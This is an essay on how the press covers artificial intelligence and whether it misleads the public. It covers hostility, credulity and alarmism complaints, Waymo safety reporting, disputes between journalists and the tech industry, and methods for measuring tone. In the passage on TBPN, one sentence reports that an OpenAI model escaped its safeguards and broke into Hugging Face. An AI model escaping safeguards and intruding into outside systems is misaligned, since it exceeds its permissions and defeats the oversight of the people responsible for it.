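# Press coverage of artificial intelligence and whether it misleads the public

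## Three complaints about AI news

Press coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) grew enormously in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and overtook other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Critics disagree about what is wrong with this coverage. Technology investors and some journalists say the press is hostile to AI companies and dismissive of what their products can do. Media scholars and critics of the industry say reporters repeat company claims without checking them. Commentators on the left and the right say the press spreads alarm about catastrophe.

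### Hostile, credulous, alarmist

The investors' version of the hostility complaint is mostly about the news business. In *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media*, a conversation for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025) argue that the collapse of traditional media's business models led to clickbait and "adversarial coverage of the tech industry", with technology cast as the villain. Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and investor, and Torenberg want founders to "go direct" and speak to the public without reporters. By June 2026 the firm was holding an event on the idea, where Andreessen, Horowitz and colleagues discussed how founders can build their own audiences (*The New Rules of Media*, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz backs many technology companies, and investors who own parts of the companies in these stories are not neutral, though that does not make them wrong.

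Some journalists make a related complaint but are less interested in how the companies come off. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper criticized a June 2025 essay in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not understand anything and are not smart in any human sense. Piper wrote in 2026 that newspapers "love printing" claims of this kind because they sound technical and give readers a reason to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings about AI. She called it "highbrow misinformation", a term she took from Joseph Heath, who used it for claims about climate change that are seldom literally false but mislead overall. In her experience, journalists and sociologists are "mostly scornful" of AI, while economists, analysts and programmers have watched it do things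 they knew to be hard. The Columbia Journalism Review reported similar views from the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who warned that nearly everyone was underestimating how far AI would go, and from the technology journalist Casey Newton.

Rasmus Nielsen, a media scholar who was directing the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford when he reviewed the research, thinks the hostility complaint gets the general picture backwards. His *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* grants that many technologists privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, but concludes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that reporters often take claims about the technology "at face value". Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, is angrier about such reporting. His *Sincerity Wins The War*, published in Where's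 Your Ed At, argues that a reporter who repeats an executive's statement and adds "said" has given up on the job, and recommends the word "allegedly".

A small example of what they object to appeared in June 2026. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and belongs to Google's parent company, posted new figures on its own safety record. CleanTechnica turned the post into an article, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), which described the cars as "much safer than human drivers" and quoted the company at length.

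The complaint that AI news is alarmist peaked in September 2026, when stories about extinction filled the news after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning. Karl Bode, a left-leaning freelance reporter, called the coverage a "work of fiction" in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He had already argued on Paris Marx's podcast that technology journalists puff up chief executives. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026), Jorge Bonilla, whose site belongs to the conservative Media Research Center, accused two of the three big American evening newscasts of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse".

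Bonilla and Bode have almost nothing in common politically, but both say that fear of AI benefits the AI industry. Bonilla suspected a campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. Bode expected protectionist AI laws to follow, and he added that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do. Both treat the fears as plainly baseless, but many AI researchers do not, and an alarming newscast is not necessarily mistaken.

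### Where the complaints collide

Piper thinks newspapers understate what AI can do, and Bode thinks they overstate it. Both could be right, but only about different stories. The New York Times alone attracts opposite complaints. Technology investors have a long-running quarrel with the paper, which they regard as hostile. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* argues that the Times is much too soft. It says a Times article on why the public dislikes AI didn't try to explain the reasons until the 38th paragraph.

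Much of the confusion comes from treating hostility to the companies and doubt about the products as one attitude, when coverage often shows one without the other. A story that AI is about to put thousands of people out of work is harsh on the employer and the AI industry, but it also implies that the technology can do all those people's jobs.

In *The Dangers of "Vibe Reporting" About AI*, Cal Newport criticized how Quartz, a business news site, covered Amazon's announcement that it would lay off 16,000 workers. Newport thought the article strongly implied that AI was replacing the workers, though it never said so. It left out details that pointed to other causes and included quotations about AI's power to disrupt work. CNBC instead tied the cuts to layers of management that had built up during a hiring spree in the Covid-19 pandemic. Newport preferred CNBC's account, with good reason, since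 Amazon's big layoffs had begun in 2022. But part of that account came from Amazon's own blog post, so it was also closer to what the company wanted people to think. CNBC's story would satisfy critics of alarmist coverage, but those who worry about company claims might ask how hard its reporters had pushed.

### How an AI story is made

Most large newsrooms give AI to beat reporters, who cover one subject full time and build up sources among companies, researchers and officials. Their stories usually start with material from someone else, such as a company announcement or a leaked internal document. Companies present their announcements, such as new models or safety figures, to look good. Employees usually leak documents because they think the public should see something the company wants to keep quiet. In both cases someone else has chosen what the reporter sees, and the reporter has to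 find out what they left out.

Journalists often have little time to follow up on AI stories. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that the industry rewards what is new and that being even a day late can hurt a story. She said coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described a "swarming effect", in which journalists see everyone on their social media feeds discussing a subject and start covering it too.

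Editors cut and reorder a reporter's text, and at most outlets they also write or approve the headline, so the reporter may not be to blame for it. A web page's public code sometimes shows who did what. For a July 2026 article on Waymo at the car site Jalopnik, the code lists Justin Hughes as the writer and Erin Marquis as "Headline Approver". It gives the source of the idea as "Other Media", which fits the swarm Warzel describes.

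News is also supposed to be separate from opinion. A news reporter sets out facts and attributes judgments to other people, while a columnist or essayist argues a case. The difference is much easier to see in a printed newspaper than in a search result. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) is a column by a freelance traffic writer, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution tagged as opinion but filed under News. Harper's essay in The Atlantic was also an argument rather than a news report, so it is weak evidence about how reporters cover AI, even if Piper is right about everything in it.

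### Framing, tone and distortion

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to stress, and it shapes how readers understand the event. Tone is how positive or negative a story is about its subject, whether or not its facts are right. Distortion is a false or misleading impression that a story leaves. Anyone who calls a story distorted has to say whether they are judging it by the evidence at the time or by what happened later.

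The three complaints are easiest to tell apart when many outlets cover the same event. On July 23, 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's president said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute also criticised the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

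WFTV, an Orlando television station, reported the finding with little comment in *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) added that injury crashes were 81% lower and called the study "some of the strongest evidence yet" that driverless cars can beat human drivers. The advantage varied by city, and the car site Carscoops put the weak result in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). In Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for public transport, Fitzgerald (2026) presented human drivers as far too low a standard to measure against and argued that money for transit would save more lives. These reports frame the finding differently, but none disputes the 68% figure.

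Jalopnik's version was more mocking. The headline of *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) continued "If You Squint Real Hard While Reading The Data". The mockery has some basis, because data on driverless cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers, as IIHS itself had complained. But the headline goes further than that complaint, and someone who saw only it would doubt a result that the researchers had stated plainly. On the evidence available that week, this is a mild distortion.

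The same study supports the safety claim in CleanTechnica's gushing June article. The article relied on Waymo's own figure, which was then 82% fewer injury crashes. A month later, IIHS independently found a reduction of 81%.

### Waymo in November 2026

A harder case came in the autumn, when two facts about Waymo supported opposite conclusions. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread widely. Similar construction-zone incidents had happened in May. The department called Waymo's freeway driving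 an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), published in Fortune, reported both the California freeway ban and the company's safety record of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Other outlets reported only one of the two. Someone who read only ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) would reasonably think the cars dangerous, while someone who had read only Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) two months earlier would think them far safer than the average driver. Fortune's headline included both facts but presented them as though one of them must be wrong.

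Waymo publishes the calculations behind its safety figure. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,020. Waymo raised the human rate to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of the total. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

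But the comparison covers only surface streets, while the ban covers only freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles on them. The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't affect it, however much it frightens the people working there. So the 82% figure doesn't show that California overreacted, and the ban doesn't show that Waymo's cars crash more than people do. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier years may apply to a rather different car.

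Judging by evidence that was public at the time, a reader who drew either of the wrong conclusions would have been misled, even if every printed sentence was true. Adding the words "on surface streets" would have prevented most of the misunderstanding.

### Three questions for the evidence

A single negative headline about Waymo shows very little about whether coverage of AI is negative overall. Researchers can test that with content analysis, in which people or software systematically code many articles for features such as tone, topic and the sources quoted.

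To find out whether the coverage is wrong, somebody has to check particular stories against what was known when they appeared or what happened afterwards. Counting negative stories will not settle the question, because a negative story can be accurate, as ABC's report of the ban was.

The third question is whether readers believe the coverage. It may not harm the public, because people skim, distrust what they read, or learn about AI by using it. Critics on every side tend to assume that readers believe it, and argue about the first two questions as if harm followed automatically. Finding out how much a story changes readers' minds takes experiments and surveys.

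## What journalists and technology companies say about each other

Technology investors were accusing reporters of hostility years before ChatGPT existed, and the complaint about AI coverage grew out of that quarrel. Most of the evidence is testimony from reporters, executives and investors about one another, and nearly all of them have something at stake. Their testimony is a poor guide to how negative the coverage is, but it helps explain why so many people in the industry expect unfair treatment. It also includes one specific allegation, about the New York Times, that outsiders can partly check.

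### From friendly coverage to the techlash

Nieman Reports' *Access, Accountability Reporting and Silicon Valley* (2016) traces the technology beat to the early 1980s, when personal computers arrived and newspapers suddenly began selling a lot of technology advertising. Newspapers did not start the beat to investigate the industry. The companies were small, and reporters could get in easily. Steven Levy, who has covered the industry for more than four decades, told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that he phoned Microsoft in 1984 to say he was coming and ended up in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room.

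Press coverage of technology companies stayed friendly after the companies had grown. Critical coverage of Google, Facebook or Amazon was still hard to find around 2011, according to Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic*. Someone curious about a new Facebook feature might have ended up reading a blog by a Facebook employee who had worked on it.

By 2016 the companies had become secretive, but many stories about them were still uncritical. David Streitfeld, a Times reporter, told Nieman Reports that the industry "wants, expects, and quite often gets upbeat pieces". Outlets often copied announcements from company blogs and added little or no reporting. The worst failure of the period was the coverage of Theranos, a startup that said it had a cheap, needle-free blood test. Business magazines put its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on their covers until The Wall Street Journal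 reported in 2015 that the technology did not work. The early Theranos profiles are a warning against access journalism, in which reporters go easy on their subjects to keep getting interviews and early information.

Journalists had begun turning to accountability reporting, which looks for wrongdoing by powerful people and institutions, before the techlash of about 2016 to 2018, when the press and politicians turned against large technology companies. For a 2015 New York Times article on working conditions at Amazon, Streitfeld and Jodi Kantor spent more than six months interviewing over 100 current and former employees. Amazon published a rebuttal on the blogging site Medium, and a few hours later Dean Baquet, then the paper's executive editor, posted a defense of the article there, according to Stratechery's *In Defense of The New York Times*. Tow Center's *Investigation and Accountability*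 lists other investigations, into Google's lobbying and into how Uber dealt with harassment.

People in the industry often give a different account. Patrick McKenzie, a writer who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe, discussed tech reporting in 2024 with Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox (transcribed as *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*). He said that if one event convinced the industry that reporters had stopped treating it fairly, it was the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In his view, reporters and security officials convinced each other that about $200,000 of advertising had corrupted a presidential election, which nobody who understood advertising could believe. He added that Barack Obama's digital team had collected voters' social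 connections from Facebook in much the same way and was admired for it.

The comparison with Obama is fair about tone, since similar conduct earned praise in one case and outrage in the other. But McKenzie seems to confuse two scandals. The small advertising purchases sound like the ones that Facebook traced to Russian accounts, while the main charge against Cambridge Analytica was that it had taken people's data without their knowledge. That charge did not depend on whether the data changed any votes. The scandal also had the opposite effect on newsrooms from the one McKenzie describes. Together with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, it persuaded editors that they had neglected the industry, and many assigned reporters to cover it full time.

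### The fights of 2020 and 2021

The quarrel became personal in July 2020, when the Times reporter Taylor Lorenz, the startup executive Steph Korey and Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who later urged founders to bypass the press, argued on social media. Axios found in *Tensions between tech industry and tech media boil over* (2020) that Lorenz had made a factual error and that criticism of it was fair, but that Srinivasan had descended into "childish taunting" that could have become dangerous bullying. He had accused Vice journalists of recording a conversation themselves but offered no evidence.

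That autumn Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, learned that the Times was preparing an article on its treatment of Black employees. *Tech vs. Journalism* (Wallace, 2021), published in New York magazine, describes it as the kind of story that Wall Street and Washington have long grumbled about and accepted, but Coinbase decided to fight it. In Wallace's summary, which is unkind to both sides, the industry felt picked on by "woke" journalists who couldn't code, and reporters felt picked on by petty rich men with bad tempers.

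The dispute over Slate Star Codex did more lasting damage. A Bay Area psychiatrist wrote the blog under the name Scott Alexander, and it was a gathering place for the rationalists, a community devoted to careful reasoning that took an early interest in the dangers of AI. In 2020 Cade Metz, a Times technology reporter, was working on an article about the blog, and the paper would not agree to leave out Alexander's real name. Alexander deleted the blog in June, and his readers sent Metz a flood of complaints. Alexander later published his real name, Scott Siskind, himself. Metz's article appeared in February 2021 under the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

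Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* examines the weakest passages in Metz's article. Metz wrote that Siskind had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", a co-author of *The Bell Curve* who proposed a link between race and IQ, and in the next sentence brought up Murray's view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. But Siskind had agreed with Murray in a post about poverty and a guaranteed basic income. Metz also reported that a memo by the Google engineer James Damore attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs solely to biological differences, though Damore had written that they "may in part explain" it. The claim about Damore is an error. The passage about Murray is a distortion on the evidence available at the time, even though each sentence is true on its own.

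It is harder to establish why this happened. Many of Siskind's admirers thought the article was revenge. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, a long blog post that agrees the article misrepresented him, dismisses that as conspiratorial and quotes the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who wrote that people at the Times "are not thinking about Scott or the site at all". It suggests that a reporter with little time came to an unfamiliar community expecting a certain kind of story, and found it. The New Yorker had published its own critical profile of the blog in 2020, and most of the blog's readers accepted it as fair. That is decent evidence that they could tolerate criticism from someone who had done the research. I don't think malice is needed to explain the Times article.

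The Times also lost a source over the dispute. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who writes about quantum computing, first said he would keep talking to Metz. Aaronson (2021) then changed his mind, writing that even helping with a story on quantum computing would reward bad practices. If enough experts do the same, reporters will know less about their subjects and make more of the errors the industry complains about.

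Four years later, Metz was still defending his approach to the same community. In August 2025 he was interviewed about his article on Silicon Valley's "techno-religion", and the transcript appeared online as *My Interview with Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. The interviewer objected that Metz had called the rationalists' concerns about AI "near-religious" when the word "concerns" would have been enough. Metz answered that his job was to explain things to laypeople, who needed to understand that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to ones that could destroy humanity. The interviewer pointed to measurements showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that the same research group had found that AI slowed programmers down. Both findings were real, and a story could have reported both without a religious metaphor. When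 the interviewer pressed him on the difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith, Metz said only that he had given his response.

### Companies that stopped answering

Reporters complain in turn that companies no longer talk to them. While reporting her best-known story in 2024, Piper learned that OpenAI was telling departing employees it would cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Before publishing, she emailed OpenAI the details of the allegation and asked to see the document, but got no reply. After the story came out, the company apologized and changed its practice. Piper told McKenzie that five years earlier she would probably have received at least an off-the-record comment, and that OpenAI might have corrected the policy before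 anyone read about it.

McKenzie described the bargain that used to make such conversations possible. A company gave reporters news that sold papers, and in return reporters listened to its side. When the company made a mistake, a press officer might confirm the facts privately and supply a statement. In his example, a bank that has wrongly foreclosed on an elderly woman asks the local paper to hold the story for a week or two, cancels the foreclosure, and then accepts the bad coverage. He said press officers now see little to gain from this, because a reporter may write an embarrassing story about the request itself. Piper pointed out that reporters also find it harder to wait when other outlets may be chasing the same facts.

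Hostile coverage alone doesn't explain why the companies withdrew, because they were already avoiding interviews in 2016. That year Amazon, Google, Uber, Apple and Facebook all declined or did not reply when Nieman Reports asked to interview them for an article on how hard it was to report on them. Levy told the Columbia Journalism Review that after he published his book on Facebook, its staff said he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". Mark Zuckerberg could now reach the public through friendly podcasters, one of whom asked him where he had gone to college. A chief executive with that option has less reason to answer difficult questions, even from a fair reporter.

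AI companies have been more welcoming, at least to some journalists. Levy sat in on meetings at Anthropic and interviewed its chief executive several times. "They want their stories told," he said, because they are making something frightening and it helps them to let a journalist in. He promises such companies a fair hearing, also talks to their critics, and thinks both sides can use the details he reports. The Times still asks companies for comment even when it expects no reply. Pui-Wing Tam, who has run its technology coverage, explained in Roush (2026), *When NY Times tech reporters reach out for company comment*, that the paper wants to check facts and does not want to surprise anybody.

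### The alleged order at the New York Times

In 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, users argued about the check marks the site gave to working journalists. During the argument, Matthew Yglesias, a political writer and co-founder of Vox, posted a thread explaining why technology investors resented journalists. He wrote that a few years earlier the Times had stopped covering technology as a business or for consumers and had begun taking an investigative approach that was "highly oppositional at all times and occasionally unfair". He called this "a very deliberate top-down decision" by people who thought the industry needed taking down a peg, but he named no source or editor. He later deleted the thread, though a copy survives on Upcarta.

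Piper supported him in a 2022 post, quoted in a comment beneath the Metz interview, saying she had heard the same from Times reporters "at the time". She said there had been a decision that technology could not be covered positively, even when a positive story was true and newsworthy. She gave a milder account in her 2024 conversation with McKenzie. A couple of people who had recently left the Times, and whose judgment she respected, felt they had received "sort of a message" that they should aim to find things in the industry that needed holding to account. She said they might be disgruntled, and that current staff had told her they had felt no such pressure and would be outraged if they did. She concluded that the understanding had existed "in some departments, in some contexts".

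An order never to print good news about an industry would seriously breach journalistic practice. But editors routinely tell investigative reporters to look for wrongdoing, and that misleads readers only if nobody at the paper covers anything else. Piper's milder version is closer to this routine instruction, though she still thought the emphasis her sources described was unacceptable. McKenzie claimed much more than her evidence supported when he wrote that everyone now knew the paper had "an official policy to slant their tech coverage".

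Her testimony shows that more than one former employee believed the paper wanted stories about wrongdoing from its technology desk. It doesn't show who gave the instruction, when, to how many people or in what words. Yglesias and Piper may not be independent witnesses, because they had worked at the same publication and could have heard the story from the same people. I think some editors most likely pushed hard for accountability stories, and reporters who wanted to write other things experienced this as a ban. Piper's stronger version could still be true, but confirming it would take a document or a named witness.

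The few public documents fit the milder version. A memo reproduced in Roush (2015), *NYTimes names Tam its new technology editor*, called Silicon Valley the most compelling business story and already mocked its "cocky corporate behemoths". When the Times promoted Tam in November 2018, the announcement, reprinted in Roush (2018), highlighted the paper's recent Facebook coverage and an article on Andy Rubin, who left Google with $90 million after an accusation of harassment. Editors clearly valued these investigations, but most newspapers praise their biggest scoops when they promote someone, and nothing in the memo discourages favorable stories.

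The Scholar's Stage cites a first-hand account from a former New York Times editor, who arrived in 2004 to run its film coverage. He recalled that reporters scrambled to match their stories to what colleagues called "the narrative", and that editors sometimes asked for a narrative a year in advance. At the Los Angeles Times, his previous employer, editors mostly asked reporters what they were hearing. His account makes a top-down decision about technology coverage more plausible but less remarkable, since he describes the film desk working the same way long before the techlash.

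The Times does not appear to have publicly answered Yglesias's claim, though it sometimes answers such allegations. EDGE Media Network's *NY Times Rebuts Former Editor's Allegations of "Anti‑Trans" Coverage Culture* reports that the company published a formal rebuttal after a former editor said in 2025 that the paper's leaders had directed anti-transgender coverage. That allegation came from a named former employee in a published interview, whereas Yglesias made his in a thread that he then took down, so the paper's silence is very weak evidence that he was right.

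Even if he was, the decision would mainly affect which stories the Times chose and their tone. A newspaper could follow such an order for years without printing a false sentence and still give readers a lopsided picture of the industry.

### Other explanations for the hostility

Piper also has an explanation that doesn't involve an order from above. She told McKenzie that advertising revenue, which used to subsidize unprofitable journalism, has fallen. Reporters therefore face targets for how many stories they write and what kinds, and many never develop the expertise that good technology reporting requires. Social media has also let companies tell their own side. Piper thinks this is mostly good, but that it ended a mutual dependence that had kept journalists and companies polite to each other.

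Lack of money may explain why a struggling website publishes a thin article on AI, but it can't explain why the Times, the best-financed newspaper in America, would look for fault. Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien* describes a company with a thriving subscription business, popular games and fast-growing advertising. Its reporters Streitfeld and Kantor had six months for their Amazon story.

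In a 2024 essay republished by Nieman Lab, Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist with a master's degree in computer science, agrees with the industry that coverage has grown more negative, but doubts that reporters dislike Silicon Valley in particular. He argues that once Google, Facebook and Uber were no longer startups, readers didn't need to be introduced to them, and reporters began to treat them like oil and drug companies, which mostly make news when they do something wrong. He adds that these companies had become the kind of powerful institution that many journalists entered the profession to challenge.

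Lee thinks reporters have bad incentives whether they cover startups or large companies. A reporter who pitches a startup as the next big thing has a reason not to ask too many questions, because the answers might kill the story. Lee says he once oversold internet-connected household devices himself. A reporter investigating a large company has an incentive to be too harsh, because a story with a clear villain is more compelling. He cites a 2022 Times article on LinkedIn, which had tested versions of its "People You May Know" feature on 20 million users. The article presented this as a possible scandal, although comparing versions of a feature is routine and the Times does it too. The research, published in the journal Science, was about how people find jobs.

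The same problem affects reporting on AI safety figures. When Waymo held a call in December 2023 to present its safety record over seven million driverless miles, another reporter told Lee he would "write something short that no one will want to read". Lee's own article drew little attention. That summer, The Washington Post had reported that fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had "surged", but it did not say how many miles drivers had covered with the system on, so readers could not tell whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous. Crashes attract more readers than safe driving does, which is one form of the pull toward bad news.

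If an order at one newspaper caused the hostility, the Times should be noticeably harsher than comparable papers, and the change should be fairly sudden. If Lee is right, coverage of each company should become more hostile as it grows, and small startups should still get gentle treatment, at the Times and elsewhere. Lee's theory also explains why critics can accuse the same press of hostility and credulity. I find it more convincing, mainly because it accounts for both Theranos's magazine covers and the attacks on Facebook. The order Yglesias describes could still have intensified a change that was happening anyway.

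Kantor, Streitfeld and their colleagues think critical coverage needs no special explanation, because they regard scrutiny as a reporter's ordinary duty when companies change how people live. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026), Wired's staff openly say they exist to hold the most powerful people and companies to account, and the magazine has gained subscribers while becoming unpopular with much of the industry. Its editors publicly made the same kind of decision that Yglesias attributed to the Times. The subscriptions also show that scrutiny can be profitable, so duty and commercial interest are hard to separate.

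Other journalists think the scrutiny has become a reflex. *Vance on what's wrong with tech coverage* (Roush, 2025) quotes Ashlee Vance, who covered technology for Bloomberg, as saying of most stories he reads that "it feels like the starting point is hostile". Vance had recently left to start his own media company, so the outlets he was criticizing were also his competitors.

### What each side stands to gain

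Many of the news organizations that cover AI companies are suing them, licensing content to them or both. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, made the publishers' case in a June 2026 speech to an industry congress in Marseille, which the Reuters Institute republished as *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. He accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property" and said their products take readers and revenue from the organizations whose work they copy. The Times has sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, and later Perplexity for copyright infringement. By the time of the speech, the litigation had lasted two and a half years and cost more than $20 million. Sulzberger also acknowledged that the Times, like some other large publishers, had signed licensing deals.

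Sulzberger expected technology leaders to call him anti-AI, and he denied it, saying that his newsroom uses AI and that he believes the technology can do a great deal of good. Readers may discount the denial because he is a litigant, but a publisher has financial reasons both to criticize AI and to praise it. It benefits if AI companies look like lawbreakers and chatbots look unreliable beside a newspaper. It also benefits if AI is enormously valuable, because that value is part of the argument for paying those who supplied the material. Sulzberger made both arguments, describing AI as the next major technological revolution and citing research that found leading assistants had significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers.

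Publishers with licensing deals face a different temptation, to go easy on a paying customer. Le Monde had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity by May 2025, and The Atlantic and Vox Media have also made deals with AI companies. Individual writers have conflicts too. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and he told the Columbia Journalism Review that he did not vote on the suit because he writes about those companies. Few readers will know about these ties unless the article mentions them.

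News organizations may not act on their commercial interests. The Nation (2026) remarked that Sulzberger's speech drew surprisingly little public reaction, although the leaders of other news organizations had a commercial reason to join his campaign. That remark concerns one speech and does not measure what newsrooms publish about AI. A proper test would compare an outlet's stories about a company before and after the outlet signed a deal with it or sued it, and would also examine stories from outlets that did neither. The comparison outlets are needed because the lawsuits and deals came in the same years that AI companies grew rich enough to attract the scrutiny Lee describes, so coverage could have changed for that reason instead.

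Grants can also influence coverage, though more subtly. Piper began writing about AI in 2018, when many colleagues saw no reason to cover it, for Future Perfect, a section of Vox funded by foundations. She said the grants freed the section to write about what mattered most rather than what drew an audience. Lee wants philanthropists to fund more reporting this way, since grants protect reporters from commercial pressures. But foundations also decide which subjects to fund. One that worries about AI catastrophe may well choose reporters who share the worry, and its choice will influence how much coverage the subject gets even if it never reads a draft. Piper's OpenAI investigation is evidence in favor of grant funding, because it dealt with contracts and equity rather than AI catastrophe and was accurate enough that the company changed course.

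The technology industry has also become involved in media. The Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owned The Washington Post well before the AI boom, and the investor Peter Thiel put $10 million into the lawsuit that bankrupted the publisher Gawker in 2016. More recently, insiders have made popular shows, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* surveyed in December 2026. OpenAI bought one of them, TBPN, in spring 2026 for more than $100 million. Its hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, discuss technology and markets, and the magazine found their analysis close to what OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces The a16z Show. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, focuses on what AI can do.

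All-In, a podcast hosted by four venture capitalists, gave a very different account of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic than the evening news did. Three days after he left, it released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the industry. Another, David Sacks, said that Coxon had offered no new evidence and that the groups behind such warnings wanted a federal department of AI. Sacks's demand for evidence was reasonable, but Palihapitiya did not hold his own theory to the same standard.

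These shows have some value as sources. Patel can explain technical details that a general newspaper would skip, and investors sometimes understand a company's business better than the reporters covering it. The Columbia Journalism Review isn't a neutral judge either, because it belongs to the profession that these programs hope to bypass. The Times is suing OpenAI, but TBPN's conflict of interest is more direct because OpenAI owns it. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped its safeguards and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI, and lawmakers called for investigations. On TBPN, Hays said that wherever there is fear, companies have an opening to sell a solution.

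## How negative AI news is

Ashlee Vance's impression is that most technology stories start from hostility. Since 2016, several research teams have coded thousands of articles for whether they portray AI positively or negatively, and most found more positive coverage than negative. Coverage has become more negative since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, with a sharp shift in early 2026. But the best available comparison shows little sign that North American newspapers are more negative about AI than about other subjects.

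### How researchers measure tone

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and a date range, pull every article containing certain words from a database, and discard those that aren't really about AI. They then write a codebook, a set of rules for classifying articles as positive, neutral or negative, which people or software apply. They also check how often different coders reach the same answer. If coders often disagree, the percentages of positive, neutral and negative articles mostly reflect who did the coding.

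Each step can change the result, starting with the choice of outlets. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted to study the news most people see, so they took the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. They point out that the Times was the main source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. Much of what scholars know about press coverage of AI is therefore about one newspaper, which is also at the center of the quarrel with Silicon Valley.

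Search words also affect which articles a study includes. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Paluch, 2026), uses only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". Paluch warns that this may miss later stories that mention only ChatGPT or language models.

An article's tone is hard to judge consistently. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg each coded the same ten articles on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. All three agreed on the tone only 25% of the time. They agreed more often on a second try with a three-point scale, but by then they had already discussed the articles. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz paid three online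 workers to rate each paragraph and got 70% agreement on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

Fast and Horvitz also had to decide how many of the three workers must spot a theme in a paragraph before it counted. When one vote was enough, about a fifth of the paragraphs flagged for military uses of AI were mistakes. Requiring all three votes removed the mistakes but missed 82% of the real examples, and it flagged only about a seventh as many paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz chose the one-vote rule, so their counts of particular hopes and fears are probably too high.

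Language models now do much of the work of classifying articles, because they can read tens of thousands of them cheaply. Researchers usually test the model on a sample that a person has labeled. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which of 42,853 articles from 27 countries described an effect of AI on people or society. One of the three researchers labeled 300 articles by hand, and the model scored 0.82 against those labels on a measure that balances false alarms against misses, where 1 means there were neither. The score is respectable, but it only shows how closely the model agreed with one person's judgment.

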